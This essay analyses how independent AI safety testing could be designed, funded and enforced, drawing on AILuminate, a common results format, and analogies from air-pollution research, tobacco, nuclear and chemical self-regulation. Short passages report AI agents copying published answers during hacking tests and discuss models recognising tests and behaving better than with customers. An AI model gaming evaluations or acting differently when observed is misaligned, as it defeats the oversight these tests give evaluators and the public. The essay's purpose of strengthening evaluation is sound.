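AI's closest equivalent to a common safety rating is AILuminate, a set of tests from the non-profit industry consortium MLCommons. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues introduced version 1.0, developed through an open process, in *AILuminate* (2025). The working group has included people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as academics and civil-society groups.

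The main test covers 12 categories of hazard. In each language it has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official grade. MLCommons has tuned several AI models to judge whether each answer breaks the rules. The grade depends on how the tested system's rate of bad answers compares with that of a reference system. For example, a reference system that gives 240 bad answers to the 12,000 private prompts has a rate of 2 percent.

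| Grade | Rule | Bad answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Over 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 361 to 720 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Very good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 12 to 119 |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of answers | Under 12 |

The private prompts help expose systems that have only learned the practice questions. Relative grades let MLCommons keep the test hard by choosing a safer reference system, but grades from before and after the change would not be comparable. A "good" grade means only that a system is about as safe as the reference, so a system with that grade in the example could still give 360 bad answers.

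The main test also stops after one question and one answer, so it cannot show whether an attacker could extract a recipe over 20 messages or whether an AI agent would do damage while carrying out a task. It counts rule-breaking answers but does not measure how much they would help somebody build a weapon. It is therefore more useful to a company buying a chatbot than to a developer deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

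MLCommons has begun to fill some of these gaps. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists 59,624 prompts, 477 images and 109 tested models across the whole AILuminate family, which now includes safety tests in English, French and Chinese. A separate test, still a draft at version 0.5, measures how much less safe a system becomes when someone attacks it with tricks, using text alone or text with images. It uses models that anyone can download, but MLCommons withholds their names from the report, so buyers cannot use the results to avoid a weak model. Tests for AI agents are in development.

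Companies can also keep their systems out of the published results. MLCommons' French results page lists systems from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia whose makers prohibited the testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. If the systems most likely to do badly are left out, the published grades will make the industry look safer than it is.

### A common format for results

Results from even a well-designed test can be confusing if people report them differently. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members that Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI host, has designed a standard format for recording the results of any AI test. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has adopted the format. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation,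 gave the coalition $63,000 for a related project. CAISI's testing is voluntary, so its adoption of the format does not oblige developers to use it.

A record in this format lists who ran the test and whether they work for the developer, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings they used, and the score. It also shows whether a high score is good or bad, which matters when the same database contains tests of coding and tests of dangerous knowledge. An optional file contains each question and answer. A facility that keeps its questions secret would have to omit that file from anything it published.

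The database held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 tests by May 2026, and converters had translated them from 31 formats. Repeating the stored runs could cost up to $370,000, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Contributors cannot quietly overwrite a record, so both LLaMA scores stay in the database, with a note of how each tester got them.

Batzner and his co-authors also used the format to check old results by rerunning 14 tests on three models and comparing the scores answer by answer. On one test, the software had picked different examples although the instructions were the same. On another, the official record for one model contained blank answers with scores of zero, while the rerun produced real answers. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a blank answer scored as zero would make a model look safe.

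Published results seldom allow such checks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5 percent of the results it examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a score. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, 94 showed a gap of more than 5 percent. Chance explains some of those gaps, because the threshold ignores random variation. A common reporting format makes the disagreements visible, but it cannot show which score is right or whether the test was worth running.

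### When a model has the answers

A model can also do well or badly for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. The simplest reason is that the questions were in its training text. IBM Research notes that many AI tests use the same questions year after year, which makes this more likely. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, launched a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its data from developers for this reason. The programme starts with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video rather than dangerous capabilities.

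AI agents can use tools, so they may find the answers during a test. CAISI searched its records of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, for solutions that agents had taken from the internet. NIST reported three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for o3 and none for nine other models. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model found a published write-up of the exercise and submitted the answer from it. When an agent copies an answer this way, its score no longer shows whether it could break into a real network.

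There were only four cases, and they made the models look more dangerous than they were, which is the safer kind of error. Other faults make models look less dangerous than they are. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the UK AI Security Institute read 6,390 transcripts of its own agent tests and found refusals and failures in using tools. Either can lower a model's score without revealing much about its skill. CAISI also recommends reading transcripts with the help of AI tools, closing loopholes, and setting clear rules about what an agent may use.

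A model that recognises a test and behaves better than it would with a customer is a harder problem. This matters most for tests of tendencies, such as the invented blackmail scenarios that Anthropic used in 2025, because the model only has to behave well during the test. It also undermines the calculated benefit of using two tests, since a model that can recognise both will pass both, however independently they were written. Reuel and colleagues say evaluators should address awareness, contamination and gaming before they run a test. Testers could give a model the same temptation in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one. If it behaved much better in the artificial one, they should distrust its good scores.

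### Several testers or one

The passenger's-side gap and the LLaMA case are both good reasons to have several competing test providers. People discovered the LLaMA problem only after two parties had published different scores. A developer would also find it harder to train a model to pass three unfamiliar tests than one familiar one.

The usual objection to adding a second test is that there are not enough experts. Founders Pledge describes the government testers in the United States, Britain and the European Union as small teams that must grow quickly. A second group of biologists might do more good by improving the first test. If they could cut its miss rate from 20 to 10 percent, it would miss less than two unimproved tests used together whenever the correlation between those two tests' errors was above 0.375. The errors of two teams from the same small field could easily be that correlated.

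That reply is a good argument against building two of everything, but a second team does not need to test every model. A flaw in a shared test affects every model tested with it, so a few checks with a different method have a fair chance of exposing it. IIHS discovered what its ratings had missed by testing only seven SUVs. AI developers could share one laboratory and one set of software, and pay a small separate team to retest a few models each year using its own question writers and scoring method.

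## Who controls the facility and its findings

Somebody has to hire the main facility's staff, choose which models it tests and decide what it publishes. The same is true of any small separate team that developers pay to retest a few models each year. The developers that fund the facility will sometimes prefer one finding to another, and they can act on that preference without changing any numbers in a report.

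### The decisions that make a tester independent

| Decision | How a funder can use it | A rule that limits this |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board | Pick people who already share its view of which dangers are real | Outsiders hold a majority of the seats |
| Who chooses the tests | Pay for tests that its models are likely to pass | A scientific committee decides, after hearing the funders |
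| Who may stop publication | Hold back a bad result until the product is on sale | The facility publishes every result by a fixed date |
| Who can cut the budget | Leave next year's money in doubt | Funders commit for several years, and some have opposing interests |
| Where staff work next | Offer good jobs to agreeable testers | Staff wait before joining a company they have tested |

Suppose three developers fund a testing facility. Each names one member of its five-member board, so together they can outvote the two outsiders. They appoint a director who sincerely believes that biological weapons are the main danger and that people exaggerate the risk of AI agents escaping control. The director spends most of the budget on virology tests. Every score the facility publishes is correct, but it learns very little about agents that break into other people's computers.

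Control over publication can mislead readers even when every study is sound. Suppose ten sound studies measure how often a safety filter fails, and five find a rate of 20 percent while five find 40 percent. If the developers can send the five studies with the higher rate back for "further review", the public sees a failure rate of 20 percent instead of the average of 30. The delay doesn't need to be long, because a developer three weeks from a launch gets most of the benefit from holding the studies back for one month.

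Funding can influence the facility's director even if nobody threatens to cut it. If three developers share a $60 million budget equally, each provides $20 million. If they vote on the budget every December, a director who receives a damaging report about one of them in October knows that developer's $20 million is at risk. A three-year notice period would help, because a developer that left would still owe $60 million and the facility would have time to replace it. Government funding would also help. If a government paid half the costs, each developer's share would fall to $10 million, or a sixth of the budget.

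Staff careers are harder to regulate. A developer would most like to hire the testers who know its models best, and a tester who hopes for an offer might soften the wording of a report without noticing. Brundage and his co-authors favour a waiting period, but a long one could discourage people from becoming testers, because few employers outside the AI companies need their skills.

### How vehicle makers paid for unwelcome findings

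The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has dealt with these problems since 1980. A 1977 change to American clean-air law required vehicle makers to show that new emission controls did not create an unreasonable health risk. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other's science, so they set up an institute that both would fund roughly equally. They agreed on a first board led by Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired.

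Two committees of outside scientists divide the institute's work. The research committee consults the sponsors, then selects and oversees the studies. The review committee judges the finished work and takes no part in choosing studies. The institute publishes the results, along with the review committee's commentary, whether or not the sponsors like them. It does not recommend regulations, so a sponsor can accept a finding and still argue about what the government should do.

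The institute's best-known test of independence involved two studies by other researchers. *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (Dockery and colleagues, 1993) followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. Pope and colleagues (1995) used American Cancer Society records on about half a million people. Both studies found higher death rates where the air contained more fine particles, and the EPA relied on them when it set its first limits on those particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard's Six Cities researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they refused to release the data publicly but agreed to let the institute arrange a reanalysis.

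An expert panel chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and a separate panel reviewed its work. The team checked the data against original records, repeated the calculations, and got almost the same results.

| Study | Comparison | Extra risk of death in the original | Extra risk in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | Most polluted city with least polluted | 26% | 28% |
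| American Cancer Society | Most polluted areas with least polluted | 17% | 18% |

Krewski and colleagues (2000) then tested other explanations for the link between particles and deaths, including smoking, education, climate and other pollutants. The link held, but it was stronger among people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data it weakened when they accounted for sulphur dioxide. The institute published these complications along with the main result, which gave industry grounds for argument but ruled out the claim that the original researchers had miscalculated.

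The institute has also published corrections that industry welcomed. In 2002, researchers it had funded at Johns Hopkins University found that the default settings of their statistical software had inflated their results for 90 American cities. They had estimated that daily deaths rose by 0.41 percent for each additional 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. The corrected figure was 0.27 percent, and a different method lowered it to 0.21 percent. The institute organised a review of this and other affected studies and published it the next year.

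The 2000 reanalysis may have been easier for vehicle makers to accept because limits on fine particles also affected power stations and many other industries. But the institute has since published findings that concern vehicles directly. In a 2022 review, it expressed high confidence that people with more long-term exposure to traffic pollution die at higher rates.

### How tobacco companies paid for honest research

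American tobacco companies also promised independent science. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which would have a respected scientist in charge and an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business. According to the historian Allan Brandt's *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), company heads had met in a New York hotel a few weeks earlier to discuss the growing evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. They hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, which helped design and run the committee.

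The Tobacco Industry Research Committee worked with real scientists. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist and former president of the University of Michigan who thought heredity explained much of the risk of cancer. Under him, the committee gave much of its money to basic research in fields such as genetics and cell biology. The work was often good, and researchers with ordinary grants could generally publish it. But this research could not settle whether cigarettes caused lung cancer, and while it continued, the tobacco companies could tell the public that scientists were still looking for the answer.

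The companies had little need to corrupt individual researchers. Cummings and colleagues (1991) surveyed scientists who held grants from the committee's successor, the Council for Tobacco Research. More than 90 percent of those who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases. The companies could fund these scientists safely because the grants were for research on other questions.

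The companies exercised more control over projects that came closer to the central question. *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (Bero and colleagues, 1995) uses internal company documents to show that lawyers selected some "special projects" without the scientific board's usual review. Freddy Homburger, whose laboratory exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke, later said that the council's representatives had pressed him not to call the resulting growths cancer and warned that he would get no more money if he published without changes. The council closed under the companies' 1998 legal settlement with the American states. In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had used the council as part of a long scheme to deceive the public.

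### Which rules differed

| Decision | Health Effects Institute | Tobacco committee and council |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | A regulator and the vehicle makers | Tobacco companies |
| Who controlled the organisation | A board that both sides had accepted | Tobacco executives, with advice from publicists and lawyers |
| Who chose the research | A committee of outside scientists | Outside scientists for ordinary grants, lawyers for some special projects |
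| Who judged the finished work | A second committee, with its own published commentary | No comparable public review |
| Who decided on publication | The institute, which published good and bad results | Usually the researchers, with pressure on some sensitive projects |

The main difference between the Health Effects Institute and the tobacco industry's research funder was that the institute had a sponsor, the EPA, that wanted an answer. If the vehicle makers had tried to steer all the money toward harmless topics, the EPA could have objected and withheld its half. An advisory board of respected scientists made little difference, since both organisations had one. Freedom to publish was not enough, because most of the tobacco grants allowed it.

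Two cases cannot prove which rule mattered most, and the companies' motives may explain the rules. Vehicle makers needed evidence that a regulator would believe, while tobacco companies could sell cigarettes for as long as the evidence seemed unsettled. Where AI developers can release a model without proving that it is safe, a testing facility that never reaches a clear conclusion does them little harm. If a government required a clear result before release, they would have a strong reason to want a tester that others trusted.

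### The car that behaved well in the laboratory

German carmakers later funded a research group of their own. Volkswagen, Daimler, BMW and the parts supplier Bosch founded the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector (usually known by its German initials, EUGT) in 2007. It too had an advisory board of academics. Bosch left in 2013, and the carmakers closed the group in 2017.

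In 2014, the group paid for an experiment in Albuquerque, New Mexico, that the carmakers hoped would show how clean modern diesel engines were. Jack Ewing described it in the New York Times article *10 Monkeys and a Beetle* (2018). Ten monkeys in sealed chambers breathed diluted exhaust, some from a new diesel Volkswagen Beetle and some from an older Ford pickup. But Volkswagen had programmed the Beetle to pollute far less in a laboratory than on the road, so even a perfect experiment would have misrepresented the air people breathe beside a road. The scientist in charge did not know about the programming. The group never published the study.

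An AI developer could mislead a facility in the same way by supplying a version of its model with stronger safeguards than the one it later sells. IIHS crash testers reduce this risk by buying most of their cars from dealers. An AI facility that tests a model before release can't do that, but it could record a digital fingerprint of the files it tested and compare it with a fingerprint of the released version. It could also repeat a few tests as an ordinary customer. Developers would have to agree to the fingerprint check in advance, and the facility would need the right to publish any mismatch.

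EUGT also funded a study in Aachen, Germany, in which 25 healthy adults breathed nitrogen dioxide, a gas in diesel exhaust, for a few hours. The researchers found no significant effects. They said the study concerned workplace exposure and had no connection with the diesel scandal. The result could be correct, but it doesn't show how years of exposure would affect a child with asthma.

### What sponsorship does to research results

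Evidence from medicine suggests that these cases are extreme examples of a common pattern. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would do so.

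Companies may sponsor studies of products that are more likely to work, which would explain part of the gap. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less well with their own results than those of unsponsored studies did. The review had too little data to tell whether sponsorship affected findings about harms to patients.

The sponsored studies looked well run, which is the most worrying finding for a testing facility. They did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. An inspector who checked only how each study was carried out would probably have missed the problem. A company can, for example, compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, or measure the outcome on which it expects to do best. Funders of an AI test could make similar choices about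 which attacker to imitate or which older model to use as a benchmark. Checking the scores would not reveal this, so outsiders need a say in the design.

### Hassabis's proposal and the plan that followed

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* that a board of "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives" would lead the body's work. The open-source representatives would speak for developers who publish their models for anyone to download.

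The body would test models for dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, and for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would update its tests every quarter, and more often later if necessary. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but submission could later become compulsory. The rules would cover frontier models from any country, whether or not the developer had published them, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. They would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities.

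Business Today's *‘We're entering a new age’* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. By mid-September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on it together. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing.

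Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted the federal government to oversee the new body. The White House drafted an order to create a public-private partnership, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reported that the White House told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government became involved. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight.

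The working group disagreed about whether the authority should test models itself or leave this to outside evaluators and the government's testers at CAISI. Some members wanted the authority to do additional tests because they thought CAISI had too few resources. The authority would set the criteria for which models needed evaluation, but the companies had not decided who could join. 李 reported that the companies did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, though more capable models from those developers could fall under the standards later.

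The working group was also considering candidates for chair, including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and for scientific adviser, including Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. The companies had not yet approached all the candidates. The advisers would bring rare expertise, but METR evaluates Anthropic's models and Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. These ties don't show that either would be biased, but experts with no connection to the companies are hard to find, so the authority would need rules about when an adviser must step aside.

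The authority had apparently not launched by 5 December 2026. News reports put the launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, though their headlines about companies "building" a watchdog could suggest that one already existed. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had confirmed in September only that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. No company appears to have announced a launch, a board or a chief executive since then.

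The White House accord on AI safety is a separate arrangement. According to CNA, each company that met officials on 3 December will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Such a committee might catch broken promises, but it would answer to the company it reviewed.

### What FINRA has that the new authority lacks

Like Hassabis, the working group took FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, as its model. But FINRA's independence depends heavily on the law and on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it.

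| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | The companies' September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | The SEC | Federal oversight | None at first |
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokers that serve the public | Voluntary at first | Membership rules undecided |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent experts and open-source representatives | Candidates for chair under discussion |
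| Who examines the firms | FINRA's staff | The new body | Outside evaluators, and perhaps the authority |

A broker that dislikes FINRA's findings usually can't leave and stay in business, so it has little power over FINRA's budget. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and the law forbids rules that restrict competition more than necessary. A small broker can therefore complain to a public agency if the large ones write rules in their own favor. Without federal oversight, a small AI developer would have no equivalent agency to complain to about the new authority, though it could still go to court.

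FINRA has also made serious mistakes. In 2009, a committee of its board reported that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford, a financier who ran a $7 billion fraud. The staff failed to pursue the warnings properly, partly because they doubted that they had authority over the certificates Stanford was selling. An AI body could make the same mistake with a dangerous model that narrowly missed its definition of "frontier".

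### The charge of a "cartel"

Cohere head Aidan Gomez, who made the "cartel" accusation, accepts that AI needs guardrails. He said the dispute was over "who writes them", who takes part and whose interests the rules protect. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reported his view that solutions should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry.

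Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument but does not seem to be using it to avoid testing altogether. In November it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments in signing a declaration that commits companies to some independent testing and common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign.

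Other critics share Gomez's concern. Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown, was winning the race. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for regulation. He warned that people might see this as "moat digging", or making it harder for new competitors to catch up. Stan reported that Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI.

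Some people doubt that such a body would achieve much even if it treated rivals fairly. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes answer public concern by creating a new organisation, without solving the problem. That was the tobacco committee's purpose in 1954. Leaders of the AI companies, unlike those of the tobacco companies, openly describe their products as dangerous, but the companies could still find it easier to set up a new organisation than to delay a release. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a related objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was disappointed that Hassabis had offered no plan for what to do once the body found a model dangerous.

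The companies mainly answer the charge of protecting themselves by pointing to the exemption for smaller developers' less capable models. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* says this sidesteps the accusation, though it does so only partly. A start-up with a modest model would avoid the cost of testing, but a company such as Cohere would face it just as it caught up with the leaders. A 30-day review also hurts a newcomer more than a company that can keep selling its previous model while it waits.

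Tests of open models are especially hard to separate from competition. If the authority required developers to show that nobody could remove a model's safeguards, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might pass by keeping their best models on their own servers, while a developer that published its model's weights would almost certainly fail. Such a rule could address a real danger and still help the founders, so it would matter a great deal whether open-source developers had helped write it. Hassabis's proposal gave them seats on the board. The September plan had not settled the question.

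The companies can also fairly point out that they asked for federal oversight and failed to get it. Some of their representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later, according to Asianet Newsable. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have let in outside evaluators without giving them the full access they were promised, because the companies still want to protect their intellectual property.

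The founders could answer much of Gomez's charge before any law passes. They could let smaller competitors, open-source developers and public bodies choose a majority of the first board, and commit their own money for several years. The best time to do so is before they appoint anyone, because a board they had chosen alone would have to vote to give up its own control.

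## What happens when a product fails a shared test

A facility with an independent board can report a bad result, but the developer may release the model anyway. Suppose a developer learns three weeks before a launch that its model would help an attacker work with a dangerous virus. Fixing the fault would delay the launch by six weeks and cost $300 million in lost sales. If the developer left the fault in place, it could expect to lose about $100 million to lawsuits and departing customers. A developer that looks only at its profits will fix the model if ignoring the result would cost it more than $200 million on top of that.

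### From a private report to a regulator's order

| Consequence | What the developer could lose | What makes the threat credible |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The excuse that it did not know | Directors who care, or a court that may later see the report |
| Report to rivals' chief executives | Its standing among people it deals with | The executives meet regularly, and an accident would hurt them too |
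| Publication | Customers, investors and public trust | A fixed publication date that no member can delay |
| Loss of membership | The facility and the other members' findings | Members value what they would lose, and the rest can manage without one firm's dues |
| Higher insurance cost | Money, or its cover | The insurer sees the results, and the developer needs the cover |
| Regulator's order | The right to sell the model | The regulator has the legal power and has used it before |

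The table lists consequences roughly from weakest to strongest, but the order can change. A developer that sells to hospitals might lose more from publication than from expulsion. Members may also hesitate to expel a rival because its models would then go untested.

Fines work only if they are large enough. A fine of $1 million a day would total $42 million over the six weeks, and the developer in the example would pay it and launch. A fine of $10 million a day would total $420 million, enough to deter the developer if it thought it had at least a 48 percent chance of having to pay. If a regulator blocks the release, the developer loses the six weeks whether or not it fixes the model, so it has nothing to gain by leaving the fault in place.

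The weaker consequences gain force when a stronger one may follow. American nuclear operators have relied on that for more than 40 years.

### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough, and that the industry should set and police its own higher standards. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

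INPO sends teams to inspect its member utilities' plants. By 1991 it was evaluating each plant about every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). INPO has no legal power over the utilities, so it depends on pressure from their peers.

The political scientist Joseph Rees described this pressure in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO gave each plant a confidential grade, and once a year its president showed the assembled chief executives the latest grades, with each utility named. An executive whose plant did badly sat among peers whose own businesses could suffer if that plant had an accident. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, the chairman of a utility that owned a nuclear plant, said the chief executives' involvement was the key to INPO's success.

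Insurance also gives utilities a financial reason to do well. GAO found that INPO sent its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers damage to plants and part of the cost of replacing their electricity. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

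The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, can shut a plant down. Its inspectors must read INPO's evaluations, but under a 1990 policy they may not copy them or base regulatory action on them. Utilities must still report serious safety problems to the NRC. INPO can also go to the NRC directly. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had done so twice, and that in one case the NRC did its own inspection and ordered a shutdown.

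INPO needed the regulator's help with Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but neither that nor pressure from other utilities had got its owner to make enough changes. In March 1987 the NRC closed Peach Bottom after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left early the next year.

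INPO's secrecy may have kept the public from learning about some safety problems. GAO found that over two years, the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. One case involved badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. INPO officials argued that publicity would make plant staff less candid and utilities more defensive. That is a good reason to keep interviews private, but an AI facility could keep them private and still publish whether a model had passed.

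### Why American reactors ran better

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time. By 2010 the figure had been above 90 percent for three years, according to Claims Journal. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that difference is about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $105 million at $40 per megawatt-hour.

Camacho cites a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Utilities therefore had a commercial reason to follow much of INPO's advice.

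Other changes could explain much of the improvement. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident. Operators gained experience, lengthened the time between refuelling stops and closed some troubled plants. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and larger companies bought reactors, which gave owners new reasons to keep them running. The comparison also starts from a bad year, when new safety requirements were probably keeping some reactors offline.

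Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers have no similar non-members to compare them with. Running time also measures reliability better than safety, because a plant can run for years with a dangerous fault that nobody notices. According to King and Lenox's summary of the book, Rees concluded that INPO was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. That seems plausible, but researchers can't tell from the running times how much INPO contributed.

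### The chemical industry's programme without penalties

The American chemical industry had a similar problem with its reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another.

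In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code called for an "ongoing reduction" in waste without saying how large, so a company could cite using less paper in its offices as progress. Companies graded themselves and sent the results to the association, and no outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

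King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. They used US government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each was, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They also estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and type, to identify firms that polluted more than comparable ones.

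Those dirtier firms were more likely to join. Members then cut their pollution relative to similar firms more slowly than non-members did. This difference was statistically significant in the simpler analyses, but not when King and Lenox accounted for lasting differences between firms or plants, partly because too few firms joined or left during the period to allow much comparison.

The result for total emissions was firmer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the yearly rate of improvement rose after the programme began.

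| Unit compared | Allows for lasting differences | Rise for non-members | Rise for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | No | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Firms | Yes | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | No | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants | Yes | 19.3 | 10.7 |

The gap between members and non-members was statistically significant in all four analyses. King and Lenox concluded that members were improving no faster than before, which fits the results for firms. In the results for plants, however, members' improvement does seem to have sped up, though by less than non-members'.

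The study does not prove that joining made companies pollute more. Total toxic emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Members may have reported their releases more carefully or made the easy cuts earlier. The analyses explained less than 7 percent of the variation between companies and did not cover accidents. But if Responsible Care had made its members much cleaner than their competitors, the difference should have appeared in these records.

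King and Lenox suggest that the programme could work as a "smoke screen". Because members all looked alike, outsiders found it harder to identify the worst polluters. A testing club would create the same problem if it let every developer display the same membership badge, whatever its models' scores.

The industry later introduced outside checks. In 2002 an industry official told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a new management system had replaced the codes and that a compulsory security programme included third-party verification. Outside certification of the whole management system followed a few years later. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes tend to combine impartial checks with pressure from government or campaign groups.

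Later findings are mixed. Economists who compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme found about three fewer accidents per 100 members' plants each year between 1996 and 2010, a period that includes the start of certification. For 1988 to 2001, before certification, they found that members' plants released roughly 16 percent more toxic air pollution than similar plants. It is unclear from these two results whether certification helped or the programme simply did more to prevent accidents than to cut pollution.

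### How well the nuclear comparison fits AI

When Rees studied INPO, its members were a few dozen utilities, most with a local monopoly, so a utility that spent an extra month on repairs did not lose customers to a plant in another state. AI developers sell to many of the same customers, who can switch within days, and a developer that delays a model by six weeks may lose its lead. Its chief executive might therefore decide to launch despite feeling embarrassed in front of rivals.

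But INPO survived competition. Utilities cut their spending on joint research as competition approached, but those with nuclear plants stayed in INPO, probably because leaving it, unlike dropping a research project, would have angered their regulators or insurers. If that is right, AI developers could compete and still accept joint inspection, provided that staying out had serious enough consequences for them.

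New nuclear companies are a closer match for AI start-ups. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The comparison is limited because many of these firms have never built a reactor and INPO developed its methods for large ones. INPO was also talking to a dozen other companies, and one firm in the federal programme hoped to join within the year. Still, the newcomers' reluctance suggests the arrangement appeals most to companies that already have a lot to lose.

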